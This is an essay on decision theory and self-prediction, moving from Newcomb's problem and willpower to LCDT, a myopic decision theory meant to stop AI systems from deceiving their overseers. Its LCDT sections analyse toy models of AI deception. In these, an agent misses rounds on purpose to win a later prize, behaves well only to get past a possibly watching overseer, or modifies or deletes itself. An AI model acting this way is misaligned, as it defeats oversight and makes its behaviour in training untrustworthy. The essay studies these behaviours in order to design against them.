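An act can also change the prediction of a later choice without influencing the choice itself. Suppose one person in five is a "finisher", who completes any two-step plan she starts, and everyone else gives up after the first step. Nine in ten finishers start such plans, but only one in ten of the others do. Out of 100 people, 18 finishers and 8 others start, so 18 of the 26 who start, or 69 per cent, finish. A woman who doesn't know which kind she is begins with a 20 per cent chance of being a finisher. If she counts starting as evidence about herself, starting is worth −1 + 4 × 0.692 = 1.77. If she doesn't,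 because starting would not turn her into a finisher, her chance stays at 20 per cent and starting is worth −1 + 4 × 0.2 = −0.2.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that decision theories disagree about whether an agent should take account of what an act reveals about the type of person she is. Let *k* stand for facts that she cannot observe and that her act does not affect, such as whether she is a finisher. The two main theories value an act *a* as follows, summing over *k* and the outcomes *o*:

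evidential: Σ P(k | a) · P(o | a, k) · U(o)

causal: Σ P(k) · P(o | a, k) · U(o)

Both theories count an act's effects, including its effects on later choices, so both would count the reminder. They differ only in the first factor, which an evidential agent might get from a self-model learned from its own past acts. Once the woman has started, the difference disappears, because a causal agent also treats its past acts as evidence. She would then expect to finish with probability 0.69 under either theory.

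The standard example of the disagreement is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected the agent to take only that box; otherwise he left it empty. An evidential agent values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A causal agent who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty values these options at $500,000 and $501,000, so she takes both.

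### Evidence from one act or from a whole policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend the two theories to agents that act, observe something, and act again. Let *h* be everything the agent has done and seen so far, *e* its next observation, and π the policy it will follow afterwards. There are three ways to value doing *a* now:

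causal: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π afterwards) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Each sum runs over the possible observations, and V(h, a, e) is the value of following π from there. The expression do(a) means the agent considers the effects of *a* but learns nothing from it about hidden facts. The action-evidential agent learns from the act it is about to take, and the policy-evidential agent also learns from the acts it plans to take afterwards. All three agents must choose a policy they would still follow at each later step. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal decision theory has no separate policy version, because an agent that learns nothing from its present act also learns nothing from its planned acts.

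In their example, half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them fond of cats. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4. Without the doctor, an infected agent falls ill at once with probability 0.8, losing 10, and otherwise meets a kitten and falls ill later. A healthy agent always meets the kitten. Petting it is worth 1 and has no effect on health, but infected agents pet it 80 per cent of the time and healthy ones only 20 per cent. Leike and Everitt published code that gives these values:

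| Policy | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| No doctor, pet the kitten | −4.4 | −6.07 | −6.89 |
| No doctor, leave the kitten alone | −5 | −4.29 | −3.55 |

The causal agent sees the doctor and would pet a kitten if it met one. The action-evidential agent also sees the doctor but would leave a kitten alone, because petting it would be a bad sign about its own health. The policy-evidential agent already takes its plan to leave the kitten alone as a sign of health, so it skips the doctor and saves the fee.

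The value of −3.55 depends on an odd detail of the model. Agents who fall ill at once still make a second choice, between two acts that do nothing, and each has probability 1/2. Conditioning on a policy therefore rules out half of these cases for reasons unrelated to kittens. Without that second choice, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go. It would skip the doctor, though, if "would leave a kitten alone" were a trait that agents have whether or not they meet one. The chance of infection given that trait is 1/5, so skipping the doctor would be worth −2. However, the formal definition conditions on what the agent does, and an agent that never meets a kitten does nothing that reveals the trait.

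Evidential agents may also refuse free information because of what they would do with it. An agent that looked inside the closed box first would take both boxes whatever it saw, since its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. Everitt and colleagues therefore calculate that looking is worth $501,000 to an action-evidential agent, while not looking and taking one box is worth $990,000. Looking and still taking one box also has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, but the agent would abandon that policy after looking.

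A causal agent, by contrast, will pay to control its later choice. Before the predictor acts, it can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If it signs, it will take one box, and the predictor will foresee this, so signing is worth $700,000, compared with $501,000 for refusing. The evidential agents refuse because they already expect to take one box.

### Willpower and the test case

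Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, bases his account of willpower, in which today's choice is a test case for later ones, on hyperbolic discounting. With this kind of discounting, value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. In a simple version, a reward of size A after D days is worth

A/(1 + D).

A person who can have 5 now or 10 in a day and a half values the first at 5 and the second at 10/2.5 = 4, so she takes the 5. Ten days earlier, she would have valued them at 0.45 and 0.8 and preferred the 10. Suppose she will face the same choice every ten days and compares always taking the smaller reward with always waiting for the larger one.

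| Choices in the series | Always take the smaller reward | Always wait for the larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 6.16 | 6.14 |
| 8 | 6.23 | 6.28 |
| 10 | 6.34 | 6.51 |

If a person adds up the rewards from a series of eight or more choices, waiting is better. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, call adding them up in this way "choice bundling". It would not help someone who discounts exponentially, because it would leave the ratio between the sooner and later rewards unchanged.

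Harrison and Lau, in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, suggest that people in experiments may prefer immediate money because they doubt the later payments will arrive. Even if they are right, bundling doesn't require hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a person values every later reward at 0.4 of its full value, regardless of the delay. They still prefer 5 now to 10 later, because the later 10 is worth only 4 to them now. But over ten such choices, always waiting is worth 40, compared with 23 for always taking the 5. Ainslie objects that this assumes the person already cares about the distant future almost as much as the near future, which he thinks people have to learn.

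A more serious difficulty is that she would do even better by taking the 5 today and waiting on the other nine occasions, which is worth 7.51. Bundling works only if she believes that giving in today makes her less likely to wait later. Waiting on all nine later occasions is worth 1.16 more to her than giving in on all of them, and waiting today is worth 1 less to her than taking the 5. So her choice today must change her probability of waiting later by at least 86 percentage points. In a series of a hundred choices, 43 points would be enough.

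People can weaken the link between a present choice and their predictions of later ones by finding excuses. Ainslie describes an alcoholic who reasons that drinking on New Year's Eve is no evidence that he will drink during the rest of the year, and then applies the same reasoning to birthdays and Saturdays. Ainslie thinks a rule of complete abstinence allows fewer such exceptions, and points out that about half of alcoholics eventually stop drinking, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters achieve lasting weight loss. The comparison fits his theory, but dieting may be harder for other reasons, such as hunger.

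He also cites an experiment in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one. More students chose the larger sums when they made all five choices at once than when they made them separately. A third group chose separately, but the researchers told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. The proportion of this group choosing the larger sums was between the proportions in the other two groups. This suggests that seeing the present choice as a test case influences people, unless the students took the remark as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

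### Does the evidence justify resisting?

In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton states the belief behind bundling as two conditionals: if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future, and if I don't, I won't. He asks whether these conditionals give a person accurate information about herself, and compares her situation to Newcomb's problem.

A causal theorist's reply depends on why the conditionals are true. If today's choice and the later ones all reflect a fixed strength of will, giving in reveals a weakness that the person already has. Resisting would not cure it, so she should take the 5. Bundling might explain why she resists, but it would not justify resisting. If she will instead remember giving in, lose confidence, and see less point in resisting next time, then giving in causes later lapses, and a causal theorist counts those lapses against it. Ainslie has this second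 process in mind when he explains why a recovering alcoholic avoids a single drink.

Ainslie supports his account with a thought experiment by John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse a cigarette today. She also has no reason to refuse if the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Ainslie concludes that refusing makes sense only while her future smoking is in doubt, and that today's cigarette matters as a precedent.

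But the angel's news removes both links. The cigarette is no longer evidence about the smoker's future, and it can no longer affect that future by damaging her confidence. To separate the two links, suppose that she will forget tonight whether she smoked. The cigarette then cannot affect her confidence tomorrow, though it may still be evidence of how weak her will is. An evidential agent might refuse it, but she would only be avoiding bad news about herself. Since people usually remember their lapses, the causal link can justify much of ordinary willpower without evidential decision theory.

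Even the causal link fails if the person knows when the series will end. In a series of ten, only seven choices remain from the fourth onwards, too few for waiting to be better, so she will give in from then on whatever she did before. That leaves at most three choices to bundle, which is also too few, so if she foresees all this she takes the 5 today. Without a known last choice, two different predictions can be self-fulfilling. She may expect to wait as long as she has never lapsed, or expect always to give in. This resembles the endless plan in which "always act" and "never act" are both stable, and Ainslie accepts that a person's choice cannot be predicted from her incentives alone.

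Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, offers a justification for keeping to a policy that doesn't depend on what today's choice reveals or causes. In his example, a person has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner so that she can work afterwards, but at dinner she prefers a second glass, just this once. Bratman argues that her policy organises her life over time and so has a better claim than a passing preference to represent where she stands. He also argues that a present preference normally overrides an earlier policy, but may not if she knows she will regret acting on it. This could give her a reason to refuse even at her last dinner, but it would not help an addict who expects no regrets.

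### When a causal agent can follow its own plan

While deciding whether to start, the woman who might be a finisher ignores what starting would show about her, but she uses that evidence once she has started. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that causal decision theory is wrong because it requires agents to use evidence in later decisions that they ignored in earlier ones, which makes it possible to construct problems in which they are certain to lose.

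Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, asks when a causal agent can carry out a plan that it would have chosen as a whole. He considers agents whose basic desires stay the same and who learn nothing relevant about the world between choices. A causal agent's choice may still change its beliefs about a prediction, so an act may look best only until the agent expects to do it. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, calls an option "ratifiable" when it would have the highest expected utility if the agent carried it out. Schwarz thinks that an agent can rationally choose only ratifiable options. A permissive version of the theory allows any of them. A stricter version, "best-equilibrium" causal decision theory, compares the expected utility each ratifiable option has given that the agent chooses it, and allows only the options that score highest.

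| Principle | Permissive version | Best-equilibrium version |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that could choose a plan as a whole could also choose each act in it when the time comes | holds under certain assumptions | fails |
| After the agent has carried out part of a plan it could choose, it could still choose the rest | holds | fails |

The counterexample to the first principle is a Newcomb problem with $100 in the closed box and nothing in the other. The agent may take one box, take both, or flip a coin to choose, and the predictor can foresee everything except how the coin lands. Before seeing the contents, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that it was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25.

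An agent choosing one act at a time can take one box and then bet that the prediction was right, for $125. If she were choosing a whole plan and expected to choose this one, she would do better to take both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, for $175. But she can't settle on that plan, because if she expected to take both boxes, she would also expect the closed box to be empty and the prediction to be right. The only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. Under the best-equilibrium version, she would therefore choose the coin only if she could control both choices at once. This extra control makes her worse off because the predictor responds to it.

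For the second principle, Schwarz proves as a lemma that if a plan has the highest causal expected utility given that the agent will follow it, then so does the rest of the plan after each step. Supposing a different later act does not change what the agent has already done, so each alternative continuation corresponds to a whole plan with the same beginning and a different ending. The original plan was at least as good as all of those plans, so its continuation is at least as good as the alternatives.

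The lemma is enough for the permissive version, because the rest of the plan remains ratifiable. Under the best-equilibrium version, a better option may become ratifiable partway through the plan. In Schwarz's example, an agent may press either, both or neither of two buttons. The only ratifiable plan is to press both, which is worth $10. Once she has pressed the first, not pressing the second also becomes ratifiable and is worth $12, so under this version she should abandon the plan.

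Schwarz needs two assumptions about self-prediction to show that each act in a plan is also ratifiable when its time comes. First, the agent must know what she would do later after any act she might choose now. Second, if she is certain that she will follow the plan, she must also be certain that starting it would lead her to finish it. Schwarz considers the first assumption implausible in general, because an agent may not know which of two equally good options she would pick later.

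Dmitri Gallow, in a comment on the post, describes a problem that looks like a sure loss for a causal agent. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has left empty the box he expects her to end up with. The next box in the circle contains $100, and the one after that contains a bill for $100. Whatever she believes about the prediction, the next box is worth $100 more to her than the one she holds, so she pays to exchange. The predictor foresaw this, so she ends up with an empty box and loses $60. She could have avoided the loss by keeping her first box.

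Schwarz replies that the agent cannot rationally settle on any box at the start. She has to remain undecided or choose at random. If she then finds out which box she has taken, she has learned something between the two choices, which his principles exclude. She should keep her box if the predictor could not foresee how her indecision would end. If the predictor could foresee this, Schwarz agrees that she has to pay to exchange the box, and he finds that case worrying. On his reply, the example does not count against the principles, but the agent still loses $60.

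### Acting for later selves without caring about them

An agent that ignores all later rewards may still make sacrifices that benefit its later selves. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent can press a button that adds 1 to its reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 from its reward in the next. It cares only about the current episode, so it seems it should press the button.

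But the agent may believe that it faced the same choice in the previous episode and reasoned in the same way. If it presses now, it probably pressed then too, and its total for this episode will be 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains now, it probably refrained then and will get 0, so it expects to be 9 better off by refraining. Even if the link is imperfect, refraining is better as long as pressing now makes it more than 10 percentage points more likely that the agent pressed last time, compared with the 86 points needed in the series of ten temptations.

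This reasoning, known as superrationality, treats similar agents as if they shared one choice. The agent hopes to benefit from its earlier self's restraint, and its later self benefits as a side effect. A causal agent would press, because nothing it does now can change the previous episode.

The argument also weakens if the agent knows which episode it is in. In the first episode, there is no earlier self whose restraint could help, so the agent presses. In the second, it can work out that it pressed in the first, so refraining would not help. The same reasoning applies to each later episode in turn, just as knowing which temptation is the last undermines willpower by reasoning backwards from the end.

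In another version, the agent loses 10 whenever it presses in an episode after the thousandth. An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the thousandth has passed. Even a causal agent has a reason to refrain in this version, because it could lose 10 immediately by pressing.

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses the button as a model of deception by AI systems, in which a system gives up reward now to gain more later. It proposes looking for a decision theory that makes agents always press the button. Causal decision theory meets several of the requirements, but according to the post, a causal agent might modify itself to accept bargains between its selves. An agent that ignored later episodes would have little reason to do this unless the change increased its reward in the current one. Within an episode, though,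 a causal agent still considers how it influences its own later choices, unless its designers also make it treat those choices as beyond its influence.

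## LCDT: a decision theory that treats its own later decisions as beyond its influence

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a design of this kind in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) because they wanted AI systems that do not deceive their overseers. They had no precise definition of deception, so they tried to rule out the broader category of choosing an act for its effect on any agent's decisions, including the agent's own later decisions.

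### How the agent changes its causal graph

LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. Like ordinary causal decision theory, it uses a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each decision, event and outcome and an arrow from each cause to its effects. An ordinary causal agent follows the arrows from its present decision to see what each act would bring about. An LCDT agent changes the graph first:

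1. On every path from its present decision to another decision, it cuts the last arrow. The other decision may be someone else's or its own later one.
2. It gives each decision that has lost an arrow a fixed probability distribution. To find this distribution, it starts with a prior *r* over its own present act, works out how the decision would really respond to each act, and averages the responses using *r*.
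3. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility in the changed graph.

For its own later acts *b*, this means

s(b) = Σ r(a′) · P(b | a′)

V(a) = Σ s(b) · Σ P(o | a, b) · U(o),

where the first sum runs over all the acts *a′* that the agent could take now. The ordinary value formula contains s(b | a), so the agent can expect different later choices after different present acts. In LCDT the self-prediction is s(b), which stays the same whatever the agent does now.

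Suppose an LCDT agent wants a door opened and could ask someone to do it. It expects the person to hear the request, but it has cut the arrow in its causal graph from hearing the request to deciding what to do. Shimi and Hubinger admit that the agent therefore sees no point in asking. The agent cuts these arrows only while it is choosing. It uses the full graph when it learns from experience, so it may know that people open doors on request.

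The agent is just as indifferent to influencing itself. It would not give up anything to get the reminder that makes it more likely to finish the two-step plan, and it has no reason to rewrite its own program. Shimi and Hubinger expect it to leave the program alone because that takes the least effort.

LCDT is myopic only in that the agent ignores its influence on decisions. It still predicts later choices and counts later rewards in full, so one commenter on the post thought "myopia" was a misleading name. The time-limited myopia that Hubinger had studied before removes later rewards but leaves the agent's influence on decisions in place. Shimi and Hubinger have no idea how to estimate the right length for a time limit that allows some planning. The system may be useless if the limit is too short, and may have time to deceive if it is too long.

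### Iterated Imitation

Shimi and Hubinger compare LCDT with ordinary causal decision theory in a problem they call Iterated Imitation. In a version with ten rounds, a human takes one of two acts in each of the first nine, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the same one. The agent knows beforehand what the human will do in these rounds, so it can match her every time. A match in the tenth round is worth 20. If the agent has failed to match her in every earlier round, the human copies its tenth act, so a match is certain. Otherwise, she picks at random.

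| Policy | First nine rounds | Tenth round, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match every time | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Miss nine times on purpose | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A causal agent misses nine times, and Shimi and Hubinger think an evidential agent would too. They regard this as a simple model of deception, in which an AI system performs badly now to gain more later. It is also a multi-step plan in which each miss loses 1 and brings no benefit unless the agent misses in all nine rounds. A causal agent that expected to match in even one later round would therefore match now.

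In the first round, an LCDT agent cuts the arrows from its present act to its later acts and to the human's tenth choice. In the changed graph, matching gains 1 and doesn't affect the last round, so the agent matches. The same calculation applies in each round up to the ninth.

In another test, based on the absent-minded driver, the agent doesn't know whether an overseer is watching. Misbehaving is worth 1 if the overseer is watching and 4 if not, and it ends the problem either way. A causal agent has a reason to behave well some of the time, to try to get past the overseer. But an LCDT agent thinks nothing it does can affect an overseer's decision, so it is indifferent when the overseer is watching and prefers to misbehave otherwise. Since it can't tell which situation it is in, it always misbehaves. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because the overseer will then see the misbehavior during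 training.

The agent's good behaviour in Iterated Imitation depends on a human setting the correct answer in the tenth round. If a machine sets it by the same rule, the path from the first act to the final prize no longer has to pass through a decision, so the agent takes that effect into account. Missing the first round then loses 1 but adds 10 to the expected prize if the agent also misses the eight rounds in between. The agent will miss on purpose if its prior gives those eight misses a probability above 10 per cent.

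### Starting a factory

An LCDT agent can carry out long plans under some priors. In Shimi and Hubinger's example, it takes the first step towards a paperclip factory because it thinks its later self will probably continue the work. It does not expect to influence its later self's decision, but it can make that self's work easier by leaving it a partly built factory.

According to Shimi and Hubinger, the prior affects a choice only if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to influence some later outcome by a path that contains no other agent, and a later agent must influence the same outcome. The factory meets both conditions, since the walls stay up by themselves and the later self can build on them.

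Even then, the prior may make no difference. If today's work would produce three paperclips and tomorrow's would produce five regardless, the expected value of tomorrow's work is the same whatever the agent does today, so it doesn't affect the choice. The prior matters when today's act changes the value of tomorrow's work, as in any plan that has value only when finished.

In the comments on the post, Steven Byrnes explained the factory example by treating the stopping and continuation assumptions as two priors. An agent with a continuation prior would start the factory, but an agent with a stopping prior would not, as long as its designers never let that prior update.

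Shimi agreed, but added that the path from the agent's act to the factory must not contain any agent. If the work required a contractor, an ordinary stopping agent would pay him, but an LCDT agent would not, because it would expect him to be equally likely to build the factory whether or not it hired him.

Shimi also said he did not know how to decide where the prior should come from. Most of the post argues that the choice of prior doesn't matter for the problems it considers, but he accepted that it matters for the factory and other multi-step plans.

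Byrnes worried that neither prior would give designers what they want. Useful reasoning takes many steps, and an agent that expects to do nothing after the next tenth of a second won't think a problem through or look up what it needs to know. But an agent that expects to continue can make long-term plans again. Shimi replied that an LCDT agent could still reason well when simulating other systems, but conceded that planning is a problem if the agent has to solve tasks directly.

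The continuation assumption does not remove the difficulty with looking things up. Suppose an agent will get 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden coin landed, and can look first, which reduces its payoff by 0.1. An ordinary causal agent looks, for a total of 0.9. An LCDT agent removes the causal link from what it sees to what it will later guess. If its prior for looking is *s*, it expects its later guess to be right with probability 0.5 + 0.5*s* whether or not it looks now. Looking therefore appears to lose 0.1 and gain nothing. Even an LCDT agent that was certain it would look would decide not to, so the only stable prediction is that it will guess without looking.

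The agent can still use information it already has when it decides. It could also look at the coin if its designers treated looking and guessing as a single decision. But it assigns no value to seeking information to improve a separate later choice.

### The two-step plan under LCDT

The two-step plan, with its two costs of 1 and its prize of 5, is a numerical example of a plan that depends on the prior. The calculation is not from Shimi and Hubinger, who do not work out an example of this kind. In reality, the agent would finish if and only if it had started. If its prior probability of starting is *s*, then after the cut its model predicts that it will finish with probability *s*, whatever it does now.

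If it starts, it pays 1 and expects a further gain of 5 − 1 = 4 with probability *s*. If it doesn't start, it still expects to pay the finishing cost with probability *s*, although finishing would then be useless. The two options are worth

start: −1 + 4s

do not start: −s.

| Prior for starting | Value of starting | Value of not starting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | does not start |
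| 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | does not start |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | tie |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | starts |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | starts |

The agent starts when *s* exceeds 1/5, so being certain that it will start and being certain that it won't are both self-confirming predictions. The first leads to a gain of 3 and the second to nothing. An ordinary causal agent that can work out its later choice has only one correct prediction in this problem: it will start and then finish. LCDT cuts the arrow between the two decisions, so the prediction that the agent won't start can also be correct.

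The threshold was 1/4 for an agent that was unsure whether it would finish but knew it would not finish a plan it had never started. It is lower here because the LCDT agent expects the same finishing cost in both cases. That cost drops out of the comparison, and the agent starts whenever

s × prize > cost of starting.

This can lead an LCDT agent to carry out a plan that loses overall. Suppose each step costs 3 and the prize is still 5. Once the agent has started, finishing gains 2, so it would finish. The whole plan loses 1, so an ordinary causal agent would refuse it. But an LCDT agent that is certain it will start values starting at −3 + 2 = −1 and not starting at −3, because it expects to pay for the second step either way. So it starts, finishes and loses 1. It correctly predicted that it would start and finish, but it was wrong about what would have happened if it had refused.

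In longer plans, the result also depends on which arrows the agent cuts. Take the ten-step plan with a cost of 1 per step and a prize of 20, and suppose each later self takes its step only if it finds the previous one done. Under Shimi and Hubinger's definition, the agent cuts the last arrow on *every* path to another decision. One path runs from the first step through the second to the third, so the agent also cuts the arrow between the second and third. Each of the nine later steps then happens independently with probability *s*. The first step is worthwhile only if 20s⁹ is more than 1, so *s* must be at least about 0.72.

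If the agent instead cuts only the arrow from the first step to the second, the nine later steps happen together or not at all, and any *s* above 1/20 is enough. The post gives some support to this reading too, since it says that a stricter variant, symmetric causal decision theory, differs from LCDT by also cutting the links between other decisions.

### Choosing the prior and the number of links to cut

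Koen Holtman, who has designed agents that plan with deliberately inaccurate models of the world, pointed out in a comment that the definition leaves the prior open, including whether it may take account of what happened before the present decision. If it may, an agent could have a high *s* for the kinds of plan it has usually finished and a low one for the rest.

Holtman does not think this freedom is necessarily bad. Designers could adjust the prior to trade off how well the agent gets things done against how strongly LCDT suppresses manipulation. He expects LCDT to impair planning "hugely" in the standard test problems for learning agents, where an agent makes many decisions and adds up its rewards. The size of the impairment would depend partly on the prior.

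If a person in the agent's environment decides each reward, an LCDT agent thinks it cannot influence her, so it rates every policy equally and stops responding to rewards. Holtman thinks that if a sensor measures the reward instead, and the graph doesn't treat the sensor as an agent, LCDT may perform very well and also reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate bystanders. He considers LCDT, time-limited myopia and steep discounting useful but imperfect safeguards.

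Shimi and Hubinger also considered a variant, LCDT[N], that keeps some of the links. The agent cuts a path only after the path has passed through *N* other decisions. LCDT[0] is LCDT, and as *N* grows without limit the variant becomes ordinary causal decision theory. An LCDT[1] agent would carry out the two-step plan without needing a prior, because it would keep the arrow from starting to finishing and so assign a value of 3 to starting and 0 to not starting.

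But one link is enough to bring back the behaviour that LCDT was meant to prevent. Shimi and Hubinger find that an LCDT[1] agent misses on purpose in Iterated Imitation, because each early act has a direct link to the final round. The agent also modifies its own program in all but one of the problems that allow this. *N* counts the decisions on a path, not the time it covers, so a small *N* does not rule out a plan with a distant payoff.

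In another variant, Nash LCDT, the agent cuts the same links but assumes that the other decisions will be the worst possible for it. Shimi and Hubinger reject this variant because it leaves the agent indifferent between its options in several of their problems. In the two-step plan, for example, the agent would assume that *s* is 1/5, the value that makes its better option as bad as possible. Both options are then worth −0.2, so the agent has no reason to choose one over the other.

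### The burned kite

The useless finishing cost in the two-step plan is a small example of a wider problem with LCDT. An act can remove another agent's options as well as influence its choice between them. In the comments, Joe Collman imagines an LCDT agent that can remark on the weather or burn someone's kite. The kite's owner can move it left, move it right or wave her arms angrily. Because the LCDT agent treats her decision as independent of its own, it assigns the same probabilities to her acts whether or not it burns the kite. After burning it, the agent could be 99 per cent sure that the kite no longer exists and 80 per cent sure that she is still flying it.

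Collman argues that in any plausible model of the world, every act that has consequences changes some agent's later options. So an LCDT agent must either believe that its acts do nothing or use a model that doesn't describe a possible world.

Holtman agrees that the model is strange but not that it contains a contradiction. He suggests that after burning the kite, the agent would picture the owner moving her hands as if an invisible kite were on the end of the string. A causal graph gives a value for every act even when the scene it describes is absurd, so the calculation never fails. But the values may be worthless, especially if the agent has to apply what it has learned to situations unlike any it has seen. In the plan with two steps worth −3 each, for example, the agent calculates the value of refusing as −3 when the true value is 0.

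Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence. He said that it arises only when the agent makes a decision and that it does not stop the agent from learning an accurate model of the world. When he asked what bad things such an agent would do, Collman suggested that it might delete itself to free disk space, since it would assume that its future self would produce the same output anyway.

Hubinger replied that this would be fine. LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, even if its aims aren't good. If the agent was going to delete itself, it would do so during training, where its developers could see and correct the behavior. Collman accepted that the agent wouldn't be deceptive but doubted that training could make it behave acceptably. He argued that, for almost any goal, it would accept arbitrarily large harm that came about through other agents in return for a tiny gain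 elsewhere.

Self-deletion is also a problem for planning. An agent with a continuation prior starts the factory because it relies on its later self to finish it, but it sees no benefit in ensuring that this later self exists. It would delete itself to gain a little disk space and still expect the factory to open. An ordinary causal agent that relied on its later self would have a reason to protect that later self.

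Collman points out that whether deletion looks attractive also depends on how someone draws the graph. If an arrow runs directly from deleting the program to having more free memory, the agent sees a gain. If the same fact is drawn as a path through the amount of memory its future self uses, the agent may cut that path, treat the amount as fixed, and see no gain.

Collman suggested that this might be repaired by adding a node to the graph, directly after the agent's decision, for the predicted change in everyone's options. If the agent treated this node as part of the other agents, it would no longer believe that someone was flying a kite that didn't exist, and would instead expect its attempt to burn the kite to fail. This would make the model consistent, but the agent would think that most of its acts achieved very little.

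The cuts also depend on the graph showing which nodes are decisions. Shimi and Hubinger note that if the graph describes a person as mechanical parts, none of which is an agent, LCDT no longer prevents the agent from deceiving that person. Likewise, if the graph represents the agent's own next decision as the state of some logic gates, the agent makes no cut there and can plan to influence that decision as an ordinary causal agent would. Shimi and Hubinger hope that AI systems will learn to recognise agents from texts about people, but they have no method for ensuring this.

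LCDT's proponents defend it mainly by arguing that some useful tasks don't require influence over anyone. Hubinger's example is an agent that imitates HCH, an idealised system in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The agent's utility depends only on how close its answer is to HCH's. It can change its own answer directly, so it has nothing to gain from influencing the people it imitates.

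Collman replied that an accurate simulation of people might contain agents. An LCDT agent trying to improve the simulation would then ignore part of the effect of each change it made, and would often misjudge the result. Hubinger called this a real concern. He thought simulating people without creating agents would be safer if it were possible, but that there might be no efficient way to do it.

### Forecasts of one's own forecasts

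LCDT still comes up in proposals for getting reliable forecasts from AI systems. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026) considers a model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon after answering. Such a model has no incentive to be accurate about an election three months away, but it has an incentive to predict the answer it will give next month. In August, its developers ask it to predict its September answer, which will be a prediction of its October forecast of the election result. They reward each of the first two answers for matching the next one, and the October forecast for matching the actual result.

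The real result at the end of the chain gives the earlier predictions a fixed target, much as the last choice does in backward induction. Arun notes that without this result, the model could predict anything as long as its later predictions agreed. Because the chain ends in a real result, a later self that could foresee a mistake would have a reason to avoid it, so the earlier self does best to predict the real result too. This argument relies on the later selves being able and willing to correct mistakes. If the model expects its next forecast to have a consistent bias, it will include that bias in its present forecast, and the error can grow along the chain. Arun expects training to reduce this error, because developers can measure and penalise the difference between each biased forecast and the next.

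Arun mentions LCDT models as one possible remedy for forecasts that affect the results they predict. A published election forecast, for example, might change how people vote, and the model could then earn its reward by making a prediction that comes true because the model made it. LCDT models would ignore the influence of their forecasts on other agents, but Arun adds that they have other problems and would need at least some modification to work here.

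One such problem is that the choice of prior can still decide which self-fulfilling forecast the model makes. Suppose candidate A wins with probability 0.95 if the model forecasts A, while candidate B wins with probability 0.8 if it forecasts B. An ordinary causal agent that wants to be right forecasts A, because that forecast is more likely to make itself true. An LCDT agent thinks the voters will respond to its prior instead of its actual forecast. If its prior for forecasting A is *s*, it gives A a chance of

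0.95s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.75s,

and forecasts A when *s* exceeds 0.4. An agent that expects to forecast A does so, and A will probably win. One that expects to forecast B does so, and B will probably win. The agent no longer picks the forecast that is best at making itself true, but it still influences the election, and its prior decides in whose favour.

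## Agents that learn to predict their own actions

An LCDT agent predicts its later choices from a fixed prior, and an agent that uses backward induction calculates them from its preferences. An agent can also learn to predict its choices from its own record. For example, a student who has finished eight of her last ten courses can expect from that record alone that she will probably finish the next one.

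Suppose an agent faces the two-step plan repeatedly, and each time it loses 1 for each step it takes and gains 5 if it finishes. At first it estimates that it has a 1 in 5 chance of finishing a plan it has started, and it gives this estimate as much weight as five past cases. After starting *n* plans and finishing *f* of them, it estimates its chance of finishing the next one it starts as (f + 1)/(n + 5).

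| Plans started | Plans finished | Predicted chance of finishing | Value of starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.73 | 1.93 |

Finishing one plan is enough to make starting worthwhile. But the agent in the top row will not start, so it may never finish one.

The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead for good moves and train a neural network to predict which moves the search will choose. The network then guides later searches. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) notes that this method works well in practice but that there is little theory about when it leads to the best choices. The paper introduces an idealised agent, Self-AIXI, to study the question.

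### Self-AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent. It begins with some probability for every environment a computer program could describe and updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, though no real computer could work out which plan that is.

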